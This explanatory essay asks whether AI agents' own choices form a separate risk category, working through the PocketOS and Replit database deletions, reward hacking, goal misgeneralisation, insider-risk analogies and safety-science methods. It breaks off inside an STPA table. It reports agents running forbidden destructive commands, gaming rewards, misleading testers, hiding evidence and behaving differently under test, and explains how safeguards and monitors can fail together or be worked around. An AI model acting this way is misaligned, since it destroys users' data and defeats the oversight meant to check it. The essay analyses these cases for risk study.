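# Do AI systems' own decisions form a separate category of risk, or is the algorithm one part of a human system?

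## What the question asks

An artificial intelligence (AI) system sometimes takes a harmful action that no person requested. People who work on AI risk disagree about how to classify such cases. The separate-category view holds that a system's own choices of action are a distinct source of danger and need their own risk category. The component view holds that an AI system is one part of a human arrangement that also includes operators, companies, incentives and rules, and that people should analyse and manage risk across the whole arrangement. The choice matters because a risk category usually has its own tests and safeguards, and sometimes its own rules about who pays for damage.

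### One deletion, described twice

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single request to PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, removed the database and the backups stored with it. The outage lasted 30 hours.

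One can describe this as the agent's choice. Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. It ran one although nobody had asked. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision", though an AI model wrote the entry's text and the OECD does not present it as an official view. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, when the founder, Jeremy Crane, asked for an explanation, the agent produced a statement that it had guessed, had acted without permission and had not understood the command. The statement is better treated as more model output than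 as the confession that press coverage took it for. The agent generated it afterwards, in reply to a question, so it is a weak guide to what produced the command.

One can also describe the same nine seconds as a failure of permissions and supervision, as Crane himself did. He said Railway's setup allowed the deletion without confirmation and kept the backups close enough to the main database for the same call to erase them. Writing as lifeof_jer in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, he blamed "systemic failures" at two vendors and dismissed the AI's deletion of the data as the surface story. Railway later told Live Science that it had restored the data and that it keeps disaster backups as well as the users' own. The size of the final loss therefore depended on Railway's backup arrangements, which had nothing to do with the model.

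Both descriptions are accurate in this case, but other cases fit one better than the other. In July 2025, an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Nolan (2025) reported that the agent had been explicitly told not to proceed without human approval, so the deletion looks more like the agent's doing. In a case that Fortune (2026) covered the following March, a user named Grigorev had removed the safety checks that should have prevented the deletion, so that one looks more like the user's doing.

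### The terms

"Decision" is the word most likely to cause confusion here. In the functional sense, a system makes a decision when it selects one of several actions in a way that depends on its inputs and its objective. A chess program clearly does this, while a thermostat barely qualifies. Using the word in this sense implies nothing about consciousness or moral responsibility. Someone who says that the PocketOS agent "decided" to delete the database need only mean that it could have acted differently, such as by stopping to ask, and that the model's processing of its instructions and surroundings determined what it did.

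An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools and allowed to take many steps toward a goal without approval for each one. The number and kind of these steps vary widely, so autonomy is a matter of degree, and engineers have graded it for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely to the levels of driving automation that regulators and carmakers use now. For AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes five levels, each named after the user's role. An operator directs every action. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any point. A consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or reaches a risky step. At the highest level of autonomy,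 an observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off switch.

Autonomy in this sense is separate from ability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) defines autonomy as the degree to which an agent acts independently of its user, and capability as how well it performs on evaluations. How well a model performs therefore doesn't determine whether it runs unsupervised or needs permission at every step. The paper adds that most agents are not fully autonomous. The user often chooses the level of autonomy. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users set when it must check with them, and Fortune found that some programmers prefer fewer checks, partly to save time.

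PocketOS nominally had something close to the approver level, since the agent was supposed to hold back from destructive commands until someone asked for them. But that rule existed only in the agent's instructions, and nothing in Railway's system enforced it. Crane was an observer during the deletion, which took nine seconds, too little time for him to find an off switch.

The setting is everything around the model in a given use: the instructions, tools, permissions, monitoring, staff and their deadlines. A sociotechnical system is larger. It consists of a technology and the people, organisations, rules and incentives through which the technology has effects. It includes Railway's product design and the market that rewards companies for working fast.

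A hazard is a source of possible harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A delete command that needs no confirmation is a hazard even when nobody uses it. The risk depends on who or what might issue the command and on what would be lost. Keeping a copy of the data where the command cannot reach it lowers the risk without changing the hazard.

### What "a separate category" can mean

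People use this phrase to make at least three different claims, and they can easily argue for one and think they have established another.

The explanatory claim is that nobody can understand the harm without facts about the model's behaviour. This seems right for PocketOS. Loose permissions explain why a deletion could succeed, but not why a model with a written instruction against destructive commands issued one. A defender of the component view can grant this, since a full account of any system includes how its parts behave. But the defender will dispute that the explanation should stop at the model's behaviour.

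The practical claim is that such harm needs its own tests and safeguards. The example gives some support for separate tests but not for separate safeguards. A confirmation step and a backup kept elsewhere would protect the company just as well from a tired employee, so neither requires a new category of risk. Testing is different because a developer can repeat the same situation thousands of times with a model, which an employer can't do with an employee. The developer can build a mock-up of the task, leave the forbidden command available, and count how often the model uses it. That rate is the model's propensity in that setting, and a review of permissions would not reveal it. So even a reader who would fix the permissions first has some reason to want the test.

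Another claim, moral or legal, is that people are less answerable because the system chose. Nothing in the PocketOS case supports it. People gave the agent access, and a company designed a service that deleted customers' data without a confirmation step. The agent cannot compensate anyone for the outage. After his own data was deleted, Grigorev told Fortune he hoped others would learn "from mistakes I made".

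It is coherent to accept the explanatory and practical claims and reject the moral or legal one. Engineers treat metal fatigue as a distinct way for an aircraft to fail, with its own theory and its own inspections, and nobody infers that the manufacturer answers less for a cracked wing. If anything the inference runs the other way. Once a developer has measured how often a model ignores a prohibition, the developer can hardly say later that nobody could have foreseen the result. (Some philosophers and lawyers do think that certain harms leave a responsibility gap, where no person could foresee or control what the machine did. PocketOS is a poor candidate, given that a confirmation prompt would probably have prevented it.)

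Some writers accept both views. The essay *AI is Both* argues that AI is an ordinary new technology, to which societies will adapt as they did to cars, and also something like a new species, comparable to the arrival of *Homo sapiens* and its effect on other animals. It concludes that AI needs both familiar risk management, such as audits and regulation, and new kinds. This is compatible with the practical claim, but the essay gives no way to tell which kind of management a particular failure calls for, which is the difficult question in a case like PocketOS.

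### Misuse, accident and structure

Much of the vocabulary for AI risk predates agents of this kind. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) described the prevailing division of these risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse risk is the possibility that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they act with malice, such as by faking a video to cause political disruption. Accident risk is the possibility that AI systems cause harm by behaving in unintended ways. The standard example is a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings and crashes.

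They objected that both parts cover only the last step in a causal chain, the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. They proposed adding a structural perspective, meaning the study of how a technology changes the incentives and circumstances in which people act, and how those incentives in turn shape the technology. Their historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. On one prominent account, its interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, though the trains worked as designed and nobody misused them. AI might have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. If it made hidden missiles and submarines easier to find, even a defensively minded state would have a reason to strike early in a crisis.

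From the structural perspective, a risk is structural if changing one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk roughly the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use "agent" to mean a person, such as a malicious user who loses access or an engineer who becomes more careful. They applied this test to the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Early commentary blamed the car's vision system. By their account, the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that jerky braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

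An agent's unrequested act is hard to classify in this scheme. It is not misuse, because nobody at PocketOS wanted the data deleted. Structure helps explain why people give agents broad permissions and skip the checks. But structural harm, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe present it, can occur even when every system works as intended, and this system did something its user had expressly ruled out.

The remaining category is accident, and its definition covers the case because the behaviour was unintended. But the definition also covers failures of a different kind. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow misperceives its surroundings, whereas an agent may perceive its situation correctly, issue a valid command that works perfectly, and still have chosen a means that its instructions forbade. The remedies that Zwetsloot and Dafoe associate with accidents are interpretability, which gives people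 insight into how a system behaves, and robustness, which keeps a system from failing badly in new circumstances. Robustness in particular is aimed at malfunction, and an agent that reliably finds forbidden shortcuts is not malfunctioning in that sense. The PocketOS case also involved an ordinary error if the agent's later statement is accurate, since the agent did not know what its command would delete.

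The two views draw opposite conclusions from the poor fit. An article in HSToday takes the separate-category view. It argues that machine-learning systems develop their own strategies for reaching objectives, which people may have specified badly or the systems may have learned wrongly, and that attention must therefore move past accidents and misuse to "the autonomous decision processes themselves". A defender of the component view can reply that events shouldn't be sorted into separate categories at all, so adding another category repeats the mistake. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as a perspective to complement the other two, so a single event can involve an unintended act, a careless person and a bad incentive. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post that draws on their work, likewise objects that the split between accident and misuse leaves out a great deal.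 Official and academic risk lists have still had to choose between the two views.

### How the two sides argue

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) tries to map the arguments people give about AI risk. It analyses the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of interviews with AI researchers, executives and critics. The revised version covers episodes 1 to 493, from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. DeepSeek and Claude then independently broke each summary into conclusions and the premises behind them, and labelled every premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. GPT-4.1 compared the two versions and settled on a final one. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk.

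For existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, the researchers paired every optimistic chain of argument with every pessimistic one and identified the premises where the two diverged. Causal claims made up 40.1% of these root disagreements, compared with the 28.6% expected from how often causal premises occur. Forecasts made up 25.7%, compared with an expected 10.7%. Value judgements were less common than expected. The guests mostly wanted the same outcomes but disagreed about how AI systems behave and what they will do next.

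One group of arguments, headed "Is the risk human misuse — or autonomous AI agency?", contains 12 optimistic chains and 16 pessimistic ones. In the largest optimistic argument, with 8 chains from 8 speakers, the speakers argue that AI systems are tools without independent will and that the danger originates with people, because the harms come from human decisions that AI enables or amplifies. This is close to a strong form of the component view. In the other 4 optimistic chains, speakers argue that the real risk is that AI will amplify existing social and economic harms.

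Most of the 16 pessimistic chains are also about people, so the split of 12 against 16 should not be read as a vote on the two views. Seven concern states or companies that use concentrated AI power for authoritarian control, and three concern malevolent actors whom AI makes more dangerous. The arguments about systems that act on their own appear under other headings. Fourteen chains from 12 speakers describe a misaligned superintelligence, a system far more capable than humans that pursues goals its makers did not intend, and ten more describe self-improving systems that escape control. Truong and colleagues describe the dispute over misuse as partly a shared worry about human actors, with disagreement over whether misuse displaces the risk from autonomous systems or compounds it.

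The counts are small and come from the guests of one podcast, whom one host selected. The researchers grouped the arguments under headings by hand, and a different grouping would give different totals. In the existential-risk debate, the two worker models found the same conflict between two chains 74.2% of the time and placed it at exactly the same premises 59.9% of the time. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted chains without reservation, which is reassuring about the extraction, but they compared the chains with summaries that models had also written. "Optimistic" also means only optimistic about extinction, and a person can hold the component view and still be quite worried. The roboticist Sergey Levine argued on the programme that current risks come from human misuse and from systems that are not yet reliable enough, and the researchers coded that one conclusion as both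 optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about the safety of AI systems.

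## The case for a separate category

Some AI researchers reject the podcast guests' view that AI systems are tools without independent will. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) wrote *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* partly to counter the belief that developers fully control what their systems do. They quote Johnson and Verdicchio, who held that designers control how their computer systems behave, and a review that defines algorithms as "basically instructions fed to a computer". They accept this definition for many purposes, but they think it leaves out how machine learning works, because designers supply a goal and a learning procedure without specifying how the system should carry out the task. They therefore distinguish agency from bugs and argue that agency produces harms of its own.

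### Four marks of agency

"Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" lists four characteristics that make a system more agentic, particularly in combination. All are matters of degree, so there is no single test that a system passes or fails. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal people give it without concrete instructions about how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if it were designed or trained to achieve a particular measurable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions far into the future.

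Chan and colleagues use the example of a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, reads the papers, looks through the bibliographies and writes the text. A more agentic system takes the topic and produces the review. The user no longer has to choose which papers are relevant, and may not be able to. A factory robot can run for a long time without an operator, but it works inside the factory and affects only the product it is making. Chan and colleagues count it as autonomous but not as an agent.

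The PocketOS agent had three of these marks to a fair degree. It had a task and some freedom over how to do it, and its command reached the live database without passing through a person. It needed little long-term planning, since a single request did the damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a civilisational disaster, allows for such cases. It counts a route to harm as autonomous when a system's sequence of decisions contributes substantially to the harm, and notes that a brief action can have lasting consequences. It also calls for evidence about the deployment as well as the behaviour, because a bad tendency causes harm only where the system can act on it and the safeguards fail. A defender of the component view would ask for the same evidence.

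If agency comes in degrees, the boundary of the category is unclear. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Agency is not a natural kind* doubts that the different senses of "agent" refer to a single concept, and suggests that they cover a wide range of traits that can occur separately. This is a fair objection to the word, but it weakens the category less, since regulators class chemicals as toxic even though toxicity depends on the dose. Someone would still have to set a threshold. Chan and colleagues suggest one above which a system could not operate in sectors such as energy, finance or criminal justice. They also call for ways to measure agency, which would be needed to apply the threshold.

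### Later statements of the view

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) puts the view more strongly, associating the most severe risks with agency itself, especially when combined with superhuman ability. They therefore want researchers to build a "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and estimate how likely various answers are, without pursuing goals in the world. For systems that remain agents, they say developers can reduce the danger by confining a system's knowledge to one field, limiting the actions open to it, shortening the period over which it can plan, or having a separate non-agentic AI check its actions. Two of these measures directly lower a system's score on Chan and colleagues' marks.

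Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also treats AI systems' own decisions as a separate category of risk. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* divides the dangers of very capable AI into autonomy risks, misuse for destruction, misuse for seizing power, economic disruption and indirect effects. Under autonomy risks, he considers what such systems might do if nobody directed them to do harm.

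Bengio and Amodei disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. Bengio and colleagues think that subgoals such as self-preservation and power-seeking are likely to emerge whatever goal people set, because they help with almost any goal. Amodei doubts the strongest form of this argument, that training will inevitably produce systems that seize power. He thinks its proponents mistake a vague conceptual argument about incentives for a proof, and he points out that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from the text they learn from. He still expects models to develop strange behaviours for many reasons, and some of those behaviours to be persistent and destructive. The separate-category view therefore doesn't depend on perhaps its most contested claim, that AI systems will seek power.

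### Means that nobody chose

The argument for a separate category begins with the freedom people give a system to choose its methods. Chan and colleagues describe a system that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, by maximising its score. In an example of reward hacking, it left the course and circled indefinitely because this earned more points than finishing the race. Nobody had told the system to circle, and it was not malfunctioning. Bengio and colleagues compare the difficulty of preventing such results to that of writing a law without loopholes. People who gain from obeying the letter of a law while defeating its purpose often work hard to find a way, and a system that searches for high scores can do the equivalent without any wish to cheat.

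The same freedom makes these systems valuable. Chan and colleagues point out that a more agentic system searches a larger space of solutions, which can include better ones than a person would have found. They cite move 37 in one of the games between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, and the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked confusing, but AlphaGo beat him. A developer who dictated every step would prevent both the circling boat and move 37. The hazard is therefore harder to remove than an ordinary defect, because removing it completely would also remove much of the reason for using an agent.

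Making a system more capable does not reliably make it behave as intended. Chan and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and others in which larger or longer-trained models showed abrupt increases in reward hacking, because a more capable model is better at finding high-scoring solutions that nobody foresaw. Even a perfectly stated goal would not be enough. Bengio and colleagues describe goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour throughout training and testing but different behaviour in use.

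### How a safeguard changes behaviour

Most hazards do not respond to the precautions against them. If engineers raise the lowest stretch of a flood wall, the water presses on the whole wall as before, and they can calculate the load. But when a system refuses an AI agent's command, the agent receives the refusal as new information. It may report the problem and wait, or it may keep trying other ways to complete the task.

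A safeguard on an agent therefore blocks certain actions and also changes what the agent does next. Suppose a filter stops 99% of the harmful commands in a company's records of past mistakes. When a tired employee mistypes a harmful command, the chance that it gets through is about 1%, and that stays about the same from day to day. But an agent that keeps trying becomes more likely with each refusal to use one of the harmful commands the filter misses. The company tested the filter on errors that were not reactions to it, so the 99% figure may be a poor guide to how well it stops an agent that does react.

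A sufficiently capable system might anticipate the safeguard without running into it first. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how people can interrupt AI agents, observes that a more capable system can better anticipate which attempts at gaining power people would detect and correct. Such a system might make only the attempts it expects to escape detection or correction. Monitors would then record fewer violations, just as they would if the system had become safer. This argument applies only to a system that already tends to seek power.

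Training could produce a similar pattern in a simpler way. If developers penalise only the violations they notice, training will tend to favour those they miss. This can happen even if the model never represents the safeguard.

The weakest part of this argument is the step from "can respond to obstacles" to "will get round them". A model can also respond to an obstacle by stopping to ask a person, and developers can train it to do so. Which response a model makes, and how often, depends on its propensity in a particular setting. But if models behave differently in the same setting, somebody has to measure each one, as proponents of the practical version of the separate-category view recommend.

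### Three barriers and 1,200 attempts

As a hypothetical example, suppose that a company puts three barriers between an agent and a database it must not change: a permission check, an automated monitor and a person who approves risky steps. If each barrier fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

That result depends mostly on the barriers failing independently. If the monitor runs on the same model as the agent, and the person approving the steps relies on a summary that model wrote, a single blind spot in the model could defeat both the monitor and the approver. If the model also helped to write the permissions, the same blind spot might have led the company to set them badly. Suppose one in ten of each barrier's failures comes from a weakness that all three share. That weakness then defeats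 all three barriers 0.1% of the time, and independent failures add less than one in a million (0.009³). The chance of a joint failure is about a thousand times higher than before, although each barrier is individually just as reliable.

Amodei argues that AI systems may share weaknesses because AI companies share training techniques and many systems may derive from a small number of base models. Their safeguards may therefore fail together. This weakens the hope that many AI systems could keep one another in check as people do, since people vary enormously. Unlike a flaw in one employee's judgement, a flaw in a model is also present in every copy, at every customer.

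Now suppose that agents make 1,200 independent attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of finding a gap through all three barriers. The chance that they all fail is 0.999^1200, or about 30%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. With the original one-in-a-million barriers, the chance of at least one success would be only about 0.12%.

The 70% figure is sensitive to its assumptions, as the following variations show.

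| Assumptions | Chance that at least one attempt succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1,200 independent attempts, each with a 0.1% chance | about 70% |
| 1,200 copies that all make the same attempt | 0.1% |
| An even chance that no gap exists; if one does, each independent attempt has a 0.2% chance of finding it | about 45% |
| Attempts made one after another, where each failure has a 1% chance of leading somebody to stop them all at once | about 9% |

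The second row is a problem for the separate-category view. If copies of a model are so alike that they fail together, they should also search alike, and 1,200 identical searches are no more likely to succeed than one. Similarity among the barriers raises the risk, but similarity among the attempts lowers it, so an advocate can't assume that the barriers are completely similar while the attempts are completely independent. Real copies probably fall somewhere between, since they receive different tasks and their outputs contain some randomness. On the other hand, the calculation holds the chance of success constant, and an agent that learns from its failed attempts, or passes on what it has learned to other agents, would do better than the table suggests.

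The calculation also assumes that the agents try 1,200 times. The table has little relevance to an agent that stops at the first refusal, because that agent makes only one attempt. The result therefore depends partly on the model's own propensity to keep trying.

The 9% figure in the last row holds only if somebody stops the agents before the next attempt begins. If all 1,200 attempts are over before anyone reads the alert, the figure goes back to 70%. Amodei's essay concerns future systems that would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In an eight-hour shift, such a system would do as much work as a person does in roughly 2 to 20 forty-hour weeks, which no single reviewer could check in detail. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification for people who audit AI systems, gives agentic AI its own category, partly because people cannot meaningfully review each decision an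 agent makes at machine speed.

However, speed and similarity alone do not establish the separate-category view. Ordinary software is also fast, and its copies are identical. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that developers have built for agents, notes that agents act faster than the people they replace and that their actions are more correlated, but it lists this under structural risks and treats mistakes and misalignment separately. A company can also slow its agents down or use a monitor from a different developer. Speed and similarity multiply the effects of whatever a model tends to do, so the case for a separate category rests mainly on models' ability to choose their own means and adapt to safeguards.

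### Evidence that the system can affect

A developer would have to run tests to replace the illustrative 0.1% with a real figure. About 3,000 test runs without a violation are needed to conclude with 95% confidence that a model breaks a rule less than 0.1% of the time, since 0.999^3000 is about 5%. Running that many tests is practical for software, but the inference assumes that the model will behave in use as it does in the tests.

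Engineers can usually assume that a bridge or a boiler will behave the same way in use as it does in tests. Amodei thinks that AI developers can't rely on this assumption, because Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of his company's models, recognised some of its pre-release tests as tests. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, writes in a Fortune commentary that agents have renamed files in ways that misled human testers and have hidden evidence of what they did. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, 3,000 runs without a violation could mean that violations are rare everywhere or that they are rare only in tests. The developer could not find out which is true by doing more runs of the same kind.

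Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software reduced emissions during official tests. Engineers wrote that software for the purpose, so investigators could look for the code and for the people who had ordered it. An AI model could learn in training to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it, and investigators would then find no engineer who had designed it to do so. Goal misgeneralisation could also make a model behave differently in tests and in real use, even if the model cannot recognise tests, when the tests resemble training more closely than real use does.

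### Goals without consciousness or malice

The argument doesn't require a mind, even though words such as "search", "try" and "recognise" suggest one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained why long before language models, when he distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one uses its material and the laws of physics, for example to predict where a ball will land. From the design stance, one uses its purpose and assumes that it functions properly, for example to predict that an alarm clock will ring at the set time. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

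Dennett judges a stance by how well it predicts behaviour. Treating a thermostat as if it wanted the room to be warm adds nothing, because we can already predict what it will do from its design. Hardly anyone could follow a chess program's calculations, and knowing that it is a chess program is not enough to predict its next move. But someone who assumes that it is trying to win and can see the threats on the board will predict its moves fairly well. This assumption concerns only the pattern of the program's behaviour, so the prediction works equally well if the program has no experiences.

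Chan and colleagues' definition of goal-directedness has the same "as if" form, and they state that their paper is not about consciousness or moral agency. Unlike the design stance, the intentional stance predicts that an AI agent blocked from one route to its goal will tend to find another. Malice is also unnecessary. The boat in CoastRunners had none, and an agent can destroy data as a side effect of trying to finish an ordinary job.

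Critics of Dennett reply that it matters to us whether a thing has an inner life, and that a robot with no thoughts would not really have beliefs, however well we could predict its behavior. This may well be right for friendship or trust, but it has little bearing on how a company should protect its database.

### The charge of anthropomorphism

Another objection is that talk of AI agency, even if it may help with prediction, misleads people about who is responsible. Chan and colleagues discuss writers who call AI agency a myth and argue that talk of what an AI "decided" hides the people who designed the system, the companies that profit from it and the often exploited workers whose labour it depends on. Chan and colleagues strongly agree that these things happen. They still conclude that AI agency, in their narrow sense, is real, and that people who rule it out in advance will fail to notice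 when they are handing their own agency over to machines. They add that attributing agency to a system "in no way shifts moral responsibility" onto it.

That last statement, about what ought to follow, doesn't answer the objection, which is about what readers will infer. There is little evidence on this. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which people who judged fictional AI robots tended to hold the developers responsible. This is mildly encouraging, but a story about a robot is different from a company's press statement after a real accident, when the company has an interest in blaming the machine.

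In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) offer a weaker defence, that there is nothing strange about anthropomorphism because it is a common metaphor in many cultures and an innate human tendency. But an innate tendency can still lead to mistakes. Dennett's defence is better because he specifies when anthropomorphic language is unjustified, which is when it gives no better predictions than a simpler description.

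Some harm by agents meets that condition. *The Law of Stop* gives the example of an agent that deletes the wrong file because it misremembered the path. The deletion served no goal, so attributing one to the agent does not help predict it, and faulty memory is a better explanation. Even on the separate-category view, such cases should stay in the existing category of malfunction. One way to tell malfunction from the pursuit of a goal is to ask what would have happened if the obstacle had been somewhere else. If the agent would have taken a different route to the same result, it was pursuing that result, but if it would have made the same slip anyway, it was just wrong. The PocketOS deletion is hard to place by this test, since the agent may have been guessing.

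### Human insiders already search for gaps

The other main objection is that none of this is new. Thieves and hackers respond to safeguards, and computer-security teams have long assumed an opponent who tries one route after another. Some employees also get around safeguards, using legitimate passwords. If existing categories cover people who behave this way, they could presumably cover software too.

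Insider risk is the existing category that fits best. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) quotes the US National Insider Threat Task Force's definition of an insider as someone who uses authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. This definition does not require malice, and guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency includes harm through carelessness or mistakes. The paper argues that AI models in high-stakes work pose the same risks as human staff and that current insider-risk programmes fail to cover them. Anthropic also makes the comparison in the title of a 2025 study of 16 models, which Willison summarised in his blog post *Agentic Misalignment*.

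The objection is right about novelty, but it is much weaker against the idea of a separate category, because insider risk is already one. Organisations that manage insider risk treat it separately from equipment failure and outside attack. They expect a person with access to make choices, so they use specific tests and safeguards, such as background checks and rules that require two people to approve a payment. An organisation that adds AI agents to its insider-risk programme has accepted most of the practical version of the separate-category view.

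The comparison also answers the worry about responsibility. A bank that treats dishonest traders as a distinct risk does not excuse the managers who failed to supervise them. Chan and colleagues make the same point with employers, who can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. Toner's policy proposal also addresses both the agents and the companies behind them. She wrote it after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. She describes agents as highly autonomous and often deceptive, and therefore wants more outside scrutiny of the companies. Regulators already oversee what happens inside trading firms, chemical plants and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and she argues that they should also examine how AI companies use their most advanced models internally. She suggests that companies repeat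 their pre-release tests on their best internal models every quarter or so.

It is less clear whether AI agents need their own category within insider risk. Many of the safeguards, including narrow permissions and good logs, also apply to AI agents, but the tests used for employees carry over less well. An employer can check a candidate's references and deter misconduct with the threat of dismissal or prison. A model has no career to lose, although its developer can rerun tests on it at will. A model with a dishonest tendency may also be running in thousands of copies, whereas a dishonest employee is one person. These differences seem large enough to justify separate tests, though they don't require a separate theory of risk.

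The insider comparison also helps correct a habit of looking at the model alone. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares a research exercise about an AI agent at a company called RobotCorp with insider-risk guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority. The exercise dealt with sabotage by a scheming AI, one that conceals its goals, and the British guidance also identifies sabotage as important. But the exercise left out the possibility that an AI might influence employees, make a malicious employee more skilled, or help an outsider get into the company's systems. In each of those cases, a person and an AI system cause the harm together, so an investigator who asked only what the model chose to do would miss part of the cause.

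## The case for treating the algorithm as one part of a human system

People who hold the component view think that humans and machines nearly always cause harm together. They rely on safety science, which grew out of the study of industrial disasters long before AI agents existed. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI. AUC, the area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model sorts cases into categories. The title echoes Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which attacked the car industry's habit of blaming crashes on reckless drivers. Kroll and colleagues think AI developers make a comparable mistake when they treat good test scores as evidence of safety. They also reject the assumption that AI is so alien that people must reinvent safety for it.

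Proponents of the component view use "AI system" to mean the model, its data and interfaces, and the staff incentives, review procedures and purchasing decisions around it. This definition settles part of the argument in advance, because if the company is part of the AI system, no failure of the system can be attributed to the model alone. Their case therefore has to rest on what the wider analysis finds that a narrower one would miss.

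### Accidents without a broken part

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow asked why serious accidents kept happening in plants with good equipment and trained staff. He sorted systems by two properties. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see at the time, often because one part does two jobs. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the one before, leaving little room to stop or try something else. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, so a mistake in one department rarely spreads before somebody can correct it. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in mostly predictable ways. A nuclear power station has both properties, and Perrow argued that a few small failures there will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread faster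 than anyone can understand them.

Perrow called these accidents normal because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not prevent them, since each one adds new interactions. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power.

The PocketOS deletion fits Perrow's description well, since the hosting company's storage held both the live data and the backups, and the whole event took nine seconds. But neither Perrow's two properties nor the loose permissions explain why the agent issued the command.

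Perrow also objected to engineers' common practice of multiplying the small failure probabilities of individual parts and then ignoring the tiny result. The same objection invalidated the one-in-a-million figure for three barriers in the previous section, where it supported the separate-category view. Both sides can use it, because a shared weakness may lie in a model or in the company that installed all three barriers.

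### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agrees with Perrow that accidents can happen when every part works as designed, but she is more hopeful about preventing them. She sees an accident as a failure of control, in which a system enters a dangerous state because nothing in it enforces the limits that would have kept it out of that state. She developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find missing limits before an accident.

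In this method, a controller is anything that issues commands to keep a process within limits, whether a person, a program or a government department. The controlled process is whatever the commands act on, and feedback is the information that comes back from it. The controller chooses its commands using a process model, its picture of the process's current state. A pharmacist's process model includes the record of what else a patient takes. If that record is out of date, the pharmacist can follow every rule, fill the prescription correctly and still harm the patient through a drug interaction.

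An analyst begins by listing the losses that matter and the hazards that could lead to them. "Hazard" has a narrower meaning here than in the first section of this reference. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines it as a state of the system that will lead to a loss when combined with worst-case conditions outside. Turning each hazard round gives a constraint, a state that the system must never enter. The analyst then draws a diagram of the controllers, with their commands running down and feedback running up, and goes through the commands one at a time to find the unsafe control actions. Leveson recognises four kinds:

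- The controller fails to give a command that safety requires.
- It gives a command that is harmful in the circumstances.
- It gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or carries on too long.

Finally the analyst works out a loss scenario for each unsafe action, meaning an account of how a controller could come to take it.

A controller can be a person or a program, so the diagram can show people controlling a model as well as a model controlling something else. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies a longer version of the checklist to a system in which language models call outside services. It examines a command that data scientists give when they modify those models, so the scientists are the controllers and the model is the controlled process.

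### A coding agent and a live database

Suppose a small company takes hotel bookings and lets a coding agent work on its live database. This arrangement is ordinary. An analyst might list the following controllers.

| Controller | What it controls | Commands and rules | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | The live database | Queries, edits, deletions | Replies and error messages |
| On-call engineer | The agent | Task, instructions, approvals, stop button | The agent's logs and summaries |
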